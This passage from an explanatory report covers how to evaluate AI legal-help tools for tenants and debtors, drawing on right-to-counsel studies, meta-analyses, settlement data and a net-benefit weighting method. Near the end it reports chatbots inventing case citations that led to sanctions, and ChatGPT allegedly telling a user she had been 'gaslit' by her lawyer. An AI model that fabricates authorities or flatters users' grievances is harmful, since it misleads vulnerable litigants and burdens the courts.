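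Cassidy and Currie then used a method that depends much less on who sought out a lawyer. The estimated reduction in possessory judgments grew to 32.1 points, and the amounts tenants owed fell instead of rising. They concluded that lawyers had gone to the tenants most likely to lose. They also mention that the results may differ because the second method measures the benefit to different people, those who got a lawyer only because the city started providing them. These tenants may have gained more than people who would have found a lawyer anyway.

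The randomized trial in Manhattan also found a larger effect than its raw comparison showed. A raw gap is therefore not a safe upper limit on what the help can achieve, and a disappointing gap doesn't necessarily mean the help failed.

### Comparing changes instead of people

Cassidy and Currie took advantage of how slowly cities introduce such programs. New York's Universal Access program became law in August 2017. Tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line would get full representation, and everyone else would get a single consultation. The city could not find enough lawyers to cover all of its roughly 180 zip codes at once, so it began with ten that already had a similar program and planned to add five more each year. Where a tenant lived and when the landlord sued now strongly influenced whether a free lawyer was available.

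This is still not a lottery. The city deliberately chose zip codes with many evictions and many families entering homeless shelters, so it would be unfair to compare their tenants directly with tenants elsewhere. Difference-in-differences avoids that by comparing how much each group of areas changed over time. The share of cases that ended in a possessory judgment shows how it works:

| | 2016 | July 2018 to June 2019 | Change |
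|---|---|---|---|
| Program zip codes | 43.2% | 36.6% | −6.6 points |
| Other zip codes | 43.7% | 40.5% | −3.2 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −3.4 points |

The 6.6-point fall includes the effects of the program and of everything else that changed in New York over those years, such as the economy or the mood of the judges. The other zip codes mostly didn't have the program during those years, so their 3.2-point fall is an estimate of the effect of everything else. Subtracting it leaves 3.4 points for the program, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 5. If the program zip codes were always poorer, that difference drops out of the subtraction because it was there in both periods.

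The comparison depends on the assumption of parallel trends, meaning that without the program, the rate in the program zip codes would have fallen by the same 3.2 points as it did elsewhere. The two groups do not have to start at the same level.

Suppose that judgments in the program zip codes had already been falling by one point a year faster than in the rest of the city. The midpoints of the two periods are about two and a half years apart, so 2.5 of the 3.4 points would have happened anyway. This is a realistic worry, because evictions had been falling across New York since 2011.

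Researchers cannot test the assumption directly, because it concerns something that did not happen, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the program started and whether anything else changed in only one of them. For example, landlords might sue less readily, or sue different tenants, once they expect to face a lawyer. Cassidy and Currie compared 53 characteristics of the cases and found a significant shift in only one, fewer than the two or three that chance alone would produce.

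### What the New York program achieved

Cassidy and Currie's full model compares cases within the same zip code before and after the program took effect there, and adjusts for monthly citywide and borough-wide changes. It estimates that the program reduced possessory judgments by 4.0 points across all cases, including those of tenants who never met a lawyer, and reduced evictions carried out by a city marshal by 1.0 point.

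These numbers are small because the program raised the share of tenants with a lawyer by only 12.4 points, and most still had none. Dividing 4.0 by 0.124 gives an effect of about 32 points among tenants who got a lawyer because of the program. The same calculation converts the effect of an offer into the effect of use in a lottery. For completed evictions, the equivalent figure is 8.4 points, with a confidence interval from about 4 to 13.

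The result for judgments held up well in two checks. It was about the same when Cassidy and Currie used only addresses with cases both before and after the program started, which removes lasting differences between apartments. It also appeared when they looked only at the ten months on either side of the start, when a slow trend has little time to build up. The evidence on completed evictions was weaker. The estimate was less certain in the first check, and there was no sharp break in the second.

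In Memphis, after the rent money ran out, lawyers seemed mainly to delay judgments. Cassidy and Currie looked for the same pattern in New York by following addresses for 15 months after a case began. Landlords did not file more new cases at those addresses, and the advantage for tenants with lawyers stayed about as large. One reason may be that a nonpayment case in New York ends automatically when the tenant pays the rent owed, so extra time to find the money can prevent an eviction.

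The figure of 32 points is less certain than the 4.0 it comes from. Court staff told the researchers that the records may leave out some tenants who got a lawyer later in the case. At worst, the records could be missing 45 percent of them. The program would then have raised representation by 22.5 points, and dividing 4.0 by that gives an effect of about 18 points per tenant. The division also assumes that the program helped only by providing lawyers, although it offered every tenant a consultation. The 4.0 has neither problem, because calculating it doesn't require knowing which tenants had a lawyer. This matters for AI help, which will usually leave much less trace in a court file than a lawyer does.

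The 4.0-point estimate is the effect of a program that actually delivered lawyers. Cassidy and Currie dated the program's start in each area by the month when the share of tenants with lawyers jumped, rather than by the city's official date, and they counted areas with no jump as untreated. In the last year of the data, fewer than half the cases in the program zip codes counted as treated. A city council considering a similar law should expect something closer to the 3.4 in the table, because its program will also fail to deliver lawyers in some places.

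### Kansas City and the two towns inside it

Kansas City introduced its program everywhere on the same day and without an income limit, so there were no untreated zip codes for comparison. *Investigating the Impact of Kansas City's Tenant Right to Counsel Program*, by Wang, McMurtry and Han, uses Grandview and Raytown instead, where tenants had no right to a free lawyer. The city almost completely surrounds these two towns, which are in the same county and have similar rents and racial makeup. The study compares January 2018 to November 2021 with June 2022 to May 2024, leaving out the months between the vote and the launch.

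| Per 100 eviction filings | Kansas City, before and after | Change | Two towns, before and after | Change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant had a lawyer | 6.4 → 20.0 | +13.6 | 5.2 → 4.8 | −0.4 | +14.0 |
| Default judgment | 45.9 → 37.5 | −8.3 | 41.5 → 37.3 | −4.2 | −4.1 |
| Eviction judgment | 60.7 → 50.9 | −9.8 | 59.8 → 51.8 | −8.0 | −1.8 |

The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *All about the tenant right to counsel in Kansas City* (2026) credits the program with the city's falls in defaults and eviction judgments. Both falls are real, but in the towns, which had no program, defaults fell half as much and eviction judgments fell four fifths as much. In Washington University in St. Louis's announcement, *Right-to-counsel program reduces likelihood of eviction*, Munz (2026) describes tenants as less likely to lose their homes, but the study measured court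 judgments and did not follow anyone's housing.

The study's statistical model estimates a reduction of 2.2 points in eviction judgments, close to the difference you get by subtracting the figures in the table. For defaults, the model estimates a reduction of only 0.8 points, compared with 4.1 from the table. These two results are hard to reconcile because they come from the same cases.

Wang and colleagues also report far more precise estimates than their data can support. Their standard error for eviction judgments is 0.05 points, but the two towns had only about 4,200 filings in total, which by a rough calculation gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. The mismatch probably arises because the usual methods for calculating standard errors need many separate areas, and this study compared only two groups. With the larger standard error, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a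 reduction of about 5 points to an increase of about 1. The program may well have reduced eviction judgments, but the results are also consistent with no effect.

The assumption of parallel trends is also doubtful. The study tested whether trends in the city and the towns had matched before the program. They differed for the number of filings, the share of tenants with lawyers and the length of cases. Eviction judgments narrowly passed the test, with a p-value of 0.066 against a threshold of 0.05, but failing to detect a difference in trends does not show that there was none.

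Still, the 2.2 points can be compared with the 79 percent success rate from KCUR. If about 14 more tenants in every 100 got a lawyer and this prevented 2.2 judgments, each extra lawyer lowered a tenant's risk by about 16 points. About 49 percent of all Kansas City tenants avoided an eviction judgment after the program began. If KCUR and the study count success in the same way, which is only roughly true, then about 42 percent of tenants without a lawyer avoided one. The raw gap between tenants with and without a lawyer is then 37 points, more than twice the estimated effect. As in the invented example, most of the gap may have nothing to do with what the lawyers did.

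The program could be better than it looks. After the law passed, the county's judges received training on tenants' rights. Lawyers there told the researchers that judges had become strict about an old rule requiring landlords who sue for unpaid rent to attach the lease and a record of payments. The same judges hear cases from Grandview and Raytown. If the program caused this change, it also helped tenants in those towns, and the subtraction wrongly removes that benefit.

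Tenants in both places could also use the Eviction Defense Document Engine, a free online tool that helps people write their own court papers. The providers thought it had probably improved results. They may be right, but the Kansas City comparison cannot show it, because subtracting one group's change from the other's removes any effect the two groups share. The same comparison would also miss any shared effect of a free chatbot that both groups could use.

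### What lawyers do that changes the result

For someone designing a substitute for lawyers, knowing which parts of a lawyer's work help is more useful than knowing that lawyers help. The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur has tried to identify those parts through meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *The Impact of Counsel* (Sandefur 2010) covers 12 studies with 72,337 cases that went to a trial or hearing. People with lawyers won more often in all 12 studies, with odds ratios from 1.19 to 13.79.

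An odds ratio compares odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. In the invented example, the odds are 62 to 38 with a lawyer and 36 to 64 without one, which gives an odds ratio of 2.9. Sandefur describes such ratios as "times more likely" to win, but 62 percent is only 1.7 times 36 percent. Selection inflates the figure further. A lawyer who raises a strong case's chance of winning from 60 to 70 percent produces an odds ratio of 1.6. Only one of Sandefur's 12 studies, the Manhattan trial, was randomized, and she says clearly that the others combine the effect of lawyers with differences between the people and cases that have lawyers and those that don't.

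She then checked whether the gap was larger where the paperwork was harder, using a survey in which Chicago lawyers rated how well an educated layperson could handle the documents in their field. In hearings about welfare benefits, which the lawyers rated as fairly simple, the odds ratio was 1.4. In fields of average difficulty, it was 6.5 in ordinary courts and 7.6 in tribunals and small claims courts, even though reformers had designed those forums for people without lawyers. This fits the idea that lawyers help by getting people through the procedure, but the evidence is thin. The figure of 1.4 comes from two studies, and asylum cases make up about 90 percent of the whole sample, so the figure of 6.5 reflects immigration more than eviction or debt.

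Sandefur's later meta-analysis, *Elements of Professional Expertise* (2015), separates the parts of a lawyer's expertise more carefully. It covers 17 studies and about 18,000 cases. Sandefur begins by objecting that earlier research had left it unclear what lawyers do in a hearing. According to Sida Liu's review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, the paper distinguishes knowledge of legal doctrine and procedure from "relational" expertise, which is knowing how to deal with the people who run a court.

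Deep knowledge of the law explained little of the difference, while handling fairly simple procedures explained more. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Attorneys in civil courts make bigger impact working the system*, Sandefur said that what matters is knowing how to "move paper around," which office to go to and when, and which wording the law recognizes.

The other part of her argument is that lawyers make courts follow their own rules. Busy eviction and immigration courts often ignore their rules of procedure and evidence when only one side has a lawyer. When both sides have one, people in the courtroom slow down and pay more attention to the law. Kansas City's rule about attaching the lease, for example, existed for years but did little until people in the courtroom began to insist on it. Judges also come to trust the lawyers they see every week, and some of that trust extends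 to the client.

New York's results fit this account quite well. Many tenants there settle in a hurried corridor conversation with the landlord's lawyer, and a judge then turns the settlement into a formal judgment. Having a lawyer reduced judgments of this kind by 22.6 points. Judgments against tenants who answered the lawsuit but missed a later court date also fell by 7.8 points, since a lawyer can go in the tenant's place. Neither reduction requires brilliant legal argument. Cases also took almost three months longer to reach a judgment.

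### What this would predict for AI help

Sandefur's findings suggest that a chatbot would not have to be an excellent lawyer to replace one, because lawyers do not seem to win mostly by knowing obscure precedents. A real part of what they contribute seems to be explaining which form to file, when it is due and what words to use, which AI can plausibly do. Sandefur also found that trained advocates without a law degree got results much closer to those of lawyers than to those of people on their own.

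But those advocates were experienced and usually turned up in court, so their success is not evidence that software on a tenant's phone can achieve the same thing. A chatbot can tell a tenant that the landlord forgot to attach the lease. In Kansas City today, a tenant who points this out often gets the case dismissed promptly. A few years ago, when judges were not enforcing the rule, a tenant with the same advice might have got nowhere, while a lawyer the judge saw every week might have succeeded. The value of the advice therefore depends on how willing the court is to listen to someone without a lawyer, and evaluators should expect the same tool's results to vary by judge.

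AI's effect on settlements is harder to predict. A tenant who has asked a chatbot beforehand what a fair agreement looks like may refuse to sign a bad one, and this could matter a lot because so much of the lawyers' effect in New York came from settlements. But the advice might not help at all if the tenant has ten minutes in a noisy corridor and the landlord's lawyer says this is the last chance to avoid eviction. Lawyers also know when to hold back, for example by not presenting a piece of evidence, which a Jotwell review of research by Shanahan, Carpenter and Mark describes as part of their strategic expertise. A tool that is good at producing documents may encourage people to file everything they can.

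Some cases are hard for anyone to win. Sandefur gives the example of a tenant who owes the rent, received proper notice and lives in an apartment in good repair. That tenant will probably lose at trial with or without a lawyer, but a lawyer can still file an answer that gives the tenant a few more weeks, or negotiate a departure that keeps the judgment off the tenant's credit record. AI might help with the answer, and an evaluator who counts only wins at trial would miss that benefit.

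Like the randomized trials, the New York study provides little guidance about people who never respond. The program's lawyers met their clients at the first court date, so they did nothing to reduce the number of tenants who failed to answer the lawsuit. An earlier study of the same program, the Furman Center's *Do Lawyers Matter?*, found that many more tenants began answering during those years, but that the increase was no larger in the program's zip codes than elsewhere in the city. Citywide outreach probably caused it.

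A link to a chatbot on the summons could reach tenants weeks before a New York lawyer would have met them, and filing an answer is a simple procedure that people without lawyers often fail to complete. If Sandefur is right about where lawyers' value comes from, a good drafting tool should reduce failures to answer the most, improve settlement terms less, and have very little effect on missed court dates unless it also sends reminders. An evaluator can record this prediction before the study starts. If tool users instead win far more trials but file answers no more often than other tenants, selection is a more likely explanation than the tool.

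## Choosing outcomes and adding up net benefit

A tool can get more tenants to file an answer and reduce defaults without reducing the number who lose their homes. Whether it looks like a success then depends on which outcomes the evaluator chose to measure. Griffin, Laskowski and Thumma (2024), in *How to Harness AI for Justice*, argue that no outcome is the "right" one and that the choice should reflect the values of those who run the tool. But those people are rarely facing eviction themselves, and they have good reason to prefer measures that make the tool look good. It helps to start by listing every step between the offer of the tool and the user's situation a year later.

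### From the offer to a home a year later

Suppose a court offers a tool to 1,000 tenants and compares them with 1,000 similar tenants who get no offer. The numbers below are invented, except the last, which comes from applying a published estimate to the row above it.

| Step | Difference per 1,000 tenants offered the tool |
|---|---|
| Use the tool | 400 more |
| File an answer | 60 more |
| Attend the settlement conference or trial | 45 more |
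| Lose by default | 40 fewer |
| Get an eviction judgment of any kind | 12 fewer |
| Stay in an emergency shelter within a year | 0.4 fewer |

Many tools fail at the first step, which is getting people to use them. Los Angeles launched an online system for settling disputes in 2021, but both sides used it in only about 1 percent of eviction cases, and five cases settled through it in two years, according to LawSites' *Stanford and L.A. Superior Court Unveil Blueprint for Court Modernization* (2025).

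The drop from 60 answers to 40 defaults is based on the same court. In Stanford University's figures for 2023, more than half of the tenants filed no answer, but only about a third of the cases ended in default. Landlords filed some 47,000 cases that year, according to *LA Superior Court*, the project page of Stanford Law School's Rhode Center, which is working with the court. So at least 7,800 tenants filed nothing and did not lose by default. Some had presumably paid or moved out, and some landlords probably dropped the case. Even if every default came from a missing answer, there were at most about two defaults for every three missing answers.

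Debt cases show a similar gap. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Paperwork Prevents Consumers From Participating in Lawsuits* (2026) reports that about 5.5 percent of California debt defendants file an answer. When defendants don't file one, 56 percent of cases end in a default judgment, so an evaluator who counts each extra answer as a default prevented will exaggerate the benefit.

Tenants who do answer usually then face the landlord's lawyer without one of their own. In Los Angeles, 92 percent of landlords had a lawyer, compared with 14 percent of tenants. Many tenants who avoid a default will still settle on the landlord's terms or lose at trial, so the table shows a much smaller change in judgments than in defaults.

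The last step uses *Eviction and Poverty in American Cities* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2022), which linked eviction cases in New York City and the Chicago area to records of tenants' shelter stays, earnings, credit and hospital visits. Courts there assign cases to judges at random, and some judges order evictions more often than others. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of an eviction order by comparing similar tenants who had strict and lenient judges. In the first year, an eviction order raised the chance of a stay in an emergency shelter by 3.4 percentage points, added 0.19 hospital visits per person and lowered earnings by $323 a quarter. In the second year, it lowered earnings by $613 a quarter.

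Each eviction judgment prevented has a 3.4 percent chance of preventing a shelter stay, so twelve fewer judgments mean about 0.4 fewer stays. No ordinary trial could detect a change that small, so most evaluators will have to measure case outcomes directly and use published estimates for later harms. This works only if the tool prevents eviction judgments. If it only delays them by two months, most of the later harms will still happen.

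The choice of published estimate also matters. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds NYC's tenant RTC improves child health, housing stability* (2025) quotes research in which children in families with a possessory judgment were eight times more likely to live in a homeless shelter afterwards. Those families may already have been worse off before the judgment. Collinson and colleagues found that tenants' earnings and credit scores were already dropping before the case, and dropped further among those who were later evicted.

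### Numbers that are easy to collect

User satisfaction is easy to measure but is very weak evidence of results. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal problems and found about 20 favorable stories for every adverse one, though their breakdown by type of opponent gives a ratio closer to ten to one. In one story, a landlord waived a fee minutes after getting a formal letter that cited the law. The researchers did not verify any of these outcomes, and only 17.3 percent of the accounts mentioned checking the advice independently. Favorable stories were about half as common when the opponent was an individual with a lawyer (26 percent) as when the opponent was an individual without one (50 percent).

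People can't easily judge legal advice by reading it. In an experiment in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on advice from an AI than on advice from a lawyer. The AI's answers were shorter and scored as harder to read, so the preference may have reflected style more than substance. A survey can still show where users get stuck. If less stress counts as a benefit, the evaluator should ask both groups about stress, since the comparison group can't rate a tool it never had.

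The number of documents a tool produces is also a poor measure. Cohen-Sasson found that more polished complaints did worse in federal court. Filing an answer is a more meaningful step, but it may only postpone a loss for someone with no defense, and in a California debt case it costs at least $225 unless the court waives the fee. When the delay itself is useful, as it was to some tenants in Memphis, the evaluator should count how many extra days the answer let the tenant stay in the home.

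The same caution applies to participation. *The Problem of Default, Part I* (Greiner and Matthews, 2015) reports a randomized trial in Boston debt cases in which two kinds of mailing each roughly doubled the rate at which defendants took part in their lawsuits. But taking part is valuable mainly if people then owe less, pay on better terms or get a wrong claim dismissed.

Fewer defaults can even come with more lockouts. *How Eviction Court Governs* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) examines 26,259 Philadelphia cases in which both sides had lawyers. When the two lawyers had not faced each other in the previous year, 17.9 percent of cases ended in default, and in 17.8 percent the tenant was served with a writ that allows a lockout. When they had met at least six times, defaults fell to 9.7 percent but served writs rose to 26.3 percent. More of these cases ended in an agreement, and many agreements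 evidently failed. The pattern doesn't show that lawyers' familiarity with each other causes lockouts, because much of it disappears after accounting for which lawyers and judges were involved. But an evaluator who looked only at defaults would think the second group of tenants was much better off.

Even eviction judgments are an unreliable count of evictions. For *Pathways to Eviction*, Summers and Steil (2024) read paper court files in Greater Boston to find every case in which a court order required the tenant to leave. Of these forced moves, 43 percent came from settlements in which the tenant agreed to move out, 34 percent from defaults, 17 percent from breaking the conditions of an earlier settlement and only 6 percent from trials. Some move-out agreements never appear as judgments, and some judgments let the tenant stay as long as she meets certain conditions. A better measure is whether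 any court order, including an approved settlement, requires the tenant to leave.

A different problem with win rates is that they leave out everyone who never went to court. Imagine that 100 people ask a chatbot whether to sue. Forty have strong claims and would win 75 percent of the time, while 60 have weak claims and would win 10 percent of the time. If the chatbot encourages them all to sue, they win 36 cases and lose 64. If it talks the 60 with weak claims out of suing, the others win 30 and lose 10. This prevents 54 losing lawsuits and 6 winning ones, so it is probably good advice even though it lowers the number of wins.

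The second chatbot also has a much higher win rate, 75 percent instead of 36, but a high rate can be a bad sign too. If a very cautious chatbot let only the ten safest claims through, nine might succeed, for a win rate of 90 percent, but 27 other people who would have won would get nothing. Following everyone who asked, including those who decided to do nothing, avoids this problem. In *Scaling Justice*, Markovich (2026) counts knowing when legal action may not serve a person's wider needs among the most valuable kinds of support, and a win rate doesn't measure that.

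### When a settlement is good for the person who signs it

Most cases that don't end in default end in a settlement, so an evaluator has to decide whether to count a settlement as a good outcome. Settlements in Boston's eviction court often aren't good outcomes for tenants. Summers (2026), in *Settlements of Adhesion*, coded all 1,577 settlements in nonpayment cases that landlords with lawyers filed there in 2019. Twelve law firms represented three quarters of these landlords, and each firm had its own standard form. More than 96 percent of these firms' settlements kept every standard term, with only the amounts and payment dates filled in.

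Massachusetts law entitles many tenants to a reduction in the rent they owe, for example because of bad conditions, but only 0.1 percent of tenants without lawyers got one. If a chatbot persuades more Boston tenants to come to court and sign the same settlement form, the settlement rate will rise, but hardly anyone will get better terms than those on the form.

The evidence on debt is more mixed. Pew Charitable Trusts looked at 400 cases from Missouri and Connecticut that ended in agreements. In 46 percent of the Missouri cases and 43 percent of the Connecticut cases, the defendant got the principal reduced, by 20 to 38 percent. Most people kept up with their payment plans. Such an agreement sounds clearly better than a default judgment with court costs added.

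But *How do consumers fare when dealing with debt collectors?* (Cheng, Severino and Townsend, 2019) found that people in Missouri who settled out of court got into more financial trouble than even those who lost in court. The study linked court files from 2007 to 2014 to credit records and used randomly assigned judges, some of whom encourage people to settle more than others do. Compared with going through the court, settling raised the chance of bankruptcy in the following year by 160 percent and of foreclosure by 130 percent.

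The likely reason is when the payments are made. In data from one large collector, 73 percent of all the money collected through settlements came in within the first month, compared with 7 percent for garnishment, which takes a capped share of each paycheck. Cheng, Severino and colleagues (2021) also report in the published version of the paper that the harm was greater for people with less financial knowledge, and that people generally overestimate what they would pay through the court.

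These two findings can both be true. Pew compared what people agreed to pay with what the collector had asked for, while Cheng and colleagues compared how people fared with how they would have fared otherwise. The agreements may also differ, and a $50-a-month plan does much less damage than a lump sum. Cheng and colleagues don't conclude whether people are better off overall, because some may settle to avoid the stress or stigma of garnishment.

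The comparison also shows why claimed savings are misleading. Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot "saved" someone $2,000 by helping them settle a $5,000 debt for $3,000. In the Missouri court data, garnishment recovered only 38 percent on average, which would be $1,900 for this debt. On that basis, the user paid $1,100 more than they would have after losing in court, and probably paid it sooner. Garnishment also has other harms, such as the embarrassment of an employer finding out, which should be counted separately.

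To judge settlements, the evaluator needs to record whether the tenant stays, the total to be paid, how much is due at once, which claims the person gives up and what happens after a missed payment. The evaluator should also note whether the person's income is protected from collection. In Pew's Connecticut sample, seven people said they owed the debt but lived on a fixed income, and six people in this situation agreed to pay between $10 and $100 a month, although a collector probably couldn't have taken that income. A tool that explained this to them might have led to fewer settlements and better results.

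### A better result or a correct one

So far "better" has meant better for the person using the tool. It could instead mean that the case is more likely to end with the legally correct result. The two goals conflict when a tenant who owes the rent and has no defense uses a chatbot to stay another three months.

One reason to judge a legal chatbot by its user's result is that people judge lawyers that way. A tenant's lawyer asks for a postponement because it helps the client, and a landlord's lawyer makes a good argument even if the tenant deserves to stay. It would be odd to demand that tenants' chatbots serve the truth when the lawyers on the other side serve their clients. The user also wants to know whether the tool will help her keep her home, and learning how accurately courts decide cases is not much use to her.

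The case for correctness is strongest when a court provides the tool, because a court is supposed to be neutral and can't aim for tenants to win more often. The Rhode Center says it aims to help the court in Los Angeles resolve disputes in "fair, accurate, and efficient ways." Landlords have interests too. The Daily Journal's *Landlords push back on Stanford study criticizing eviction practices* (2025) quotes their lawyers, who complain that the Stanford team's earlier report ignored the financial and procedural burdens on owners. If a tenant without a defense stays three extra months, the owner can lose three months' rent, and that owner may have only one apartment to let.

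In practice the goals overlap more than this suggests. If the law entitles many Boston tenants to a rent reduction but almost none get one, a tool that helps tenants win more reductions will usually bring results closer to what the law requires. But the average result can't show when the tool moves results further from the law, so it's worth checking correctness separately.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) show how to do this in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. They worked with judges and court attorneys to turn California's rules for debt buyers into a checklist, which covered, for example, whether the collector had proved that it owned the debt and had sued in time. Law students then applied the checklist to 188 Los Angeles cases in which the court had already granted a default judgment. Three students checked each case, and the majority decided.

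The study found that 4 percent of the judgments should not have been granted at all and 10 percent should have been for less money. In 32 percent, there were errors that the collector should have corrected before getting a judgment. That error rate should worry anyone who cares about legal correctness, but a debtor gains little if the collector fixes the papers and gets the same judgment a month later.

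Students spent an average of 14 minutes on each case, compared with about four minutes for the court's own attorneys. At the students' pace, reviewing 1,000 cases three times each would take roughly 700 hours, so checking a random sample of a few hundred is more realistic. The reviewers should not know who was offered the tool.

Reviewers also need more than the court file. If a tenant with mold in the bedroom never answered the lawsuit, the file contains only the landlord's version, and a careful reviewer may conclude that the default was correct. A short interview with the tenant about the facts would help, as long as the evaluator interviews both groups.

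### Adding up gains, harms and costs

Once the evaluator has measured several outcomes, some will probably have improved and others worsened. Net benefit puts them on one scale:

**Net benefit = (w₁ × Δ₁) + (w₂ × Δ₂) + … − costs**

Each Δ is the change in one outcome that the offer caused, counted over everyone offered the tool. It is positive if the change is good and negative if it is bad. Each w is a weight for how much one unit of that change matters, and the costs must be in the same units as the weights. The tenants in the earlier example had 12 fewer eviction judgments. Suppose the trial also found these harms:

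| Change per 1,000 people offered the tool | Weight of each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 12 fewer eviction judgments | 100 | +1,200 |
| 8 more people with a worse settlement | 40 | −320 |
| 3 more sanctions | 30 | −90 |
| **Users' balance** | | **+790** |
| 400 extra hours for courts and opponents | h | −400 × h |

The tool is clearly worth having for users as a group. Its overall value depends on h, the weight of an hour of other people's time. The total is 390 at a weight of 1, −10 at 2 and −410 at 3. It reaches zero at 790 ÷ 400, or just under 2. A weight of 2 means that 50 hours of work for courts and opponents are as bad as one eviction judgment. Whether someone should support the tool therefore depends on whether they think an eviction judgment is worse than about 50 hours of that work.

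The other weights matter just as much. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest as before.

| What changes | Users' balance | Total if an hour weighs 1 | Hour weight at which the total is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 790 | 390 | 2.0 |
| A worse settlement weighs 100 instead of 40 | 310 | −90 | 0.8 |
| A sanction weighs 300 instead of 30 | −20 | −420 | None |
| 3 of the 12 avoided judgments would have been legally correct, and count against the tool | 190 | −210 | 0.5 |

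The settlement row is quite realistic. If the eight worse settlements are agreements to move out, those tenants lose their homes just as they would after a judgment, and only four households in 1,000 have avoided a forced move. The sanction row fits the view that a fine or a limit on future filings is ruinous for a poor household. How to find and grade such harms is a separate question, but three cases in 1,000 can decide the result if each one is bad enough. The last row no longer measures only the net benefit to users, because it counts three cases from the landlords' side.

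Weights are value judgments, but evidence can narrow them down. Collinson and colleagues estimate that an eviction order costs a tenant about $3,700 in earnings over two years. If that were the only harm, 100 points would be worth $3,700 and the tool would pass only if an extra hour cost less than about $74, which is less than most lawyers charge. Counting shelter stays, hospital visits and damaged credit would raise that limit. Asking tenants would also raise it, since those in the Memphis trial valued a lawyer at about nine times what the effect on earnings could justify.

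Some of the 400 hours may not belong among the harms. A default takes little court time because nobody hears the defendant's side, and a judge who spends an hour on a valid defense is doing what courts are for. An hour spent on a motion that cites invented cases is wasted. An evaluator who can separate these two kinds of hours should weight them differently.

It is easy to count the same benefit twice. A filed answer matters because it may prevent a judgment, so it should get no weight of its own if judgments are already in the sum. The same goes for shelter stays if the weight of 100 already reflects the risk of homelessness. Extra days in the home can have their own weight, but only in cases where the tenant still had to leave.

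The evaluator should ask tenants, landlords and court staff how much weight to give each outcome, and publish those weights before seeing any results. Otherwise the evaluator might be tempted to pick weights that make the tool look good. The final report should list the change in each outcome separately, with its margin of error, so that readers who disagree with the weights can redo the sum. It should also list outcomes that nobody could trace, because leaving them out treats them as if nothing had happened.

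### Who gains and who loses

A positive total can hide harm to one group. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 tenants are comfortable reading English and 200 mainly read Spanish. The tool prevents 16 judgments in the first group and causes four in the second, perhaps because it mistranslates a deadline. The total is still 12 fewer judgments, but the rate is 20 fewer per 1,000 English readers and 20 more per 1,000 Spanish readers.

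Evaluators should report results at least by language, disability and income. Markovich warns that technology without support often widens gaps, because people who are better at interpreting information and acting on it benefit most. The same result can also affect groups differently. Collinson and colleagues found that eviction affected housing and work mainly for Black tenants and women, so a raw count of prevented judgments may overstate the benefit of a tool that mostly helps other tenants. A payment plan that suits someone with a steady wage can be a bad deal for someone living on disability benefits that a collector could not garnish.

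Court files seldom record any of this, so the evaluator has to ask people when they enter the study, before they know whether they will get the tool. The evaluator should also choose the groups in advance, because anyone who checks 20 groups will probably find one that did badly by chance. With only 200 Spanish readers, four extra judgments could easily be due to chance too, which is a reason to enroll more Spanish readers or have a fluent speaker check the Spanish version before the court prints the link on every summons.

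## Counting sanctions and less visible harms

In the worked example, three extra sanctions per 1,000 people could make a helpful tool look harmful, depending on how much weight each sanction got. So an evaluator needs to know how often the help causes harm. Sanctions are the easiest harm to find because a judge usually puts them in writing, but they are probably a small share of all harms.

### What courts do about invented citations

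Chatbots sometimes hallucinate, citing court decisions that don't exist or attaching invented quotations to real ones. A litigant who files these errors is responsible for them, even without legal training. In federal court, Rule 11 requires everyone who signs a filing to make a reasonable check that the law supports it. In *Polinski v. United States* (October 2025), the judge reminded a self-represented plaintiff that he must at least confirm that the cases he cites exist, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The legal blog post *Sanctions* reports that a California appeals court held in *Sheerer v. Panas* (March 2026) that the state's case law against hallucinated citations applies equally to people without lawyers.

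Courts often warn litigants before sanctioning them. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes a federal order about a litigant named Kimmel, whom the court had told to verify his citations. His next filings still cited dozens of fake or misrepresented cases. He blamed editing errors, and the court fined him $2,900.

Fines can be much smaller. In another order that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, Michael Jarrus and his mother were each fined $300 for three misrepresented citations. The judge reasoned that Jarrus could afford something because he was paying about $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus. An order to pay the other side's legal fees can cost far more. The largest sanction in one database of such cases by March 2026 was more than $66,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*.

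Some penalties that cost no money do more damage than fines. A judge can strike a document, which removes it from the case. If that document was a tenant's only answer to an eviction lawsuit, she may be in default as if she had never filed it. A judge can also dismiss a plaintiff's case, or bar someone from filing anything more without permission.

### Donald Sauve and Graciela Dela Torre

After his divorce, Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old Minnesota man, sued his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge in federal court. His first complaint, written by hand, asked for $275,000. The court dismissed it within a month because it had no jurisdiction to hear the case. Three months later he sued again with the help of ChatGPT and Claude. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*, which retells a New York Times report, describes a neatly typed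 complaint with 50 additional filings, including a "Case Law Synthesis." Someone had to read each one, and a clerk had to caption it and enter it in the docket, as TechSpot points out.

Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the second suit in a 14-page ruling and ordered that any further filings from Sauve be "shredded without any additional notice." Sauve, who was living in his car, told the newspaper he planned to keep using AI.

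Sauve's two suits are about as close as one person's story can come to a comparison with and without AI. He lost both times, and he had brought a hopeless claim before he used the chatbots, so they probably didn't make him lose a winnable case. But the volume increased in the second suit, which took the court far more work and left Sauve with an order that he hadn't received after the first.

Most of what is public about Graciela Dela Torre's case comes from her opponent. She settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024 and signed a release. About a year later, her lawyer told her that the release prevented her from reopening the claim. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports the insurer's allegation that she uploaded her correspondence with the lawyer to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit," and that ChatGPT agreed she had. She fired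 her lawyers and asked the court to reopen the case.

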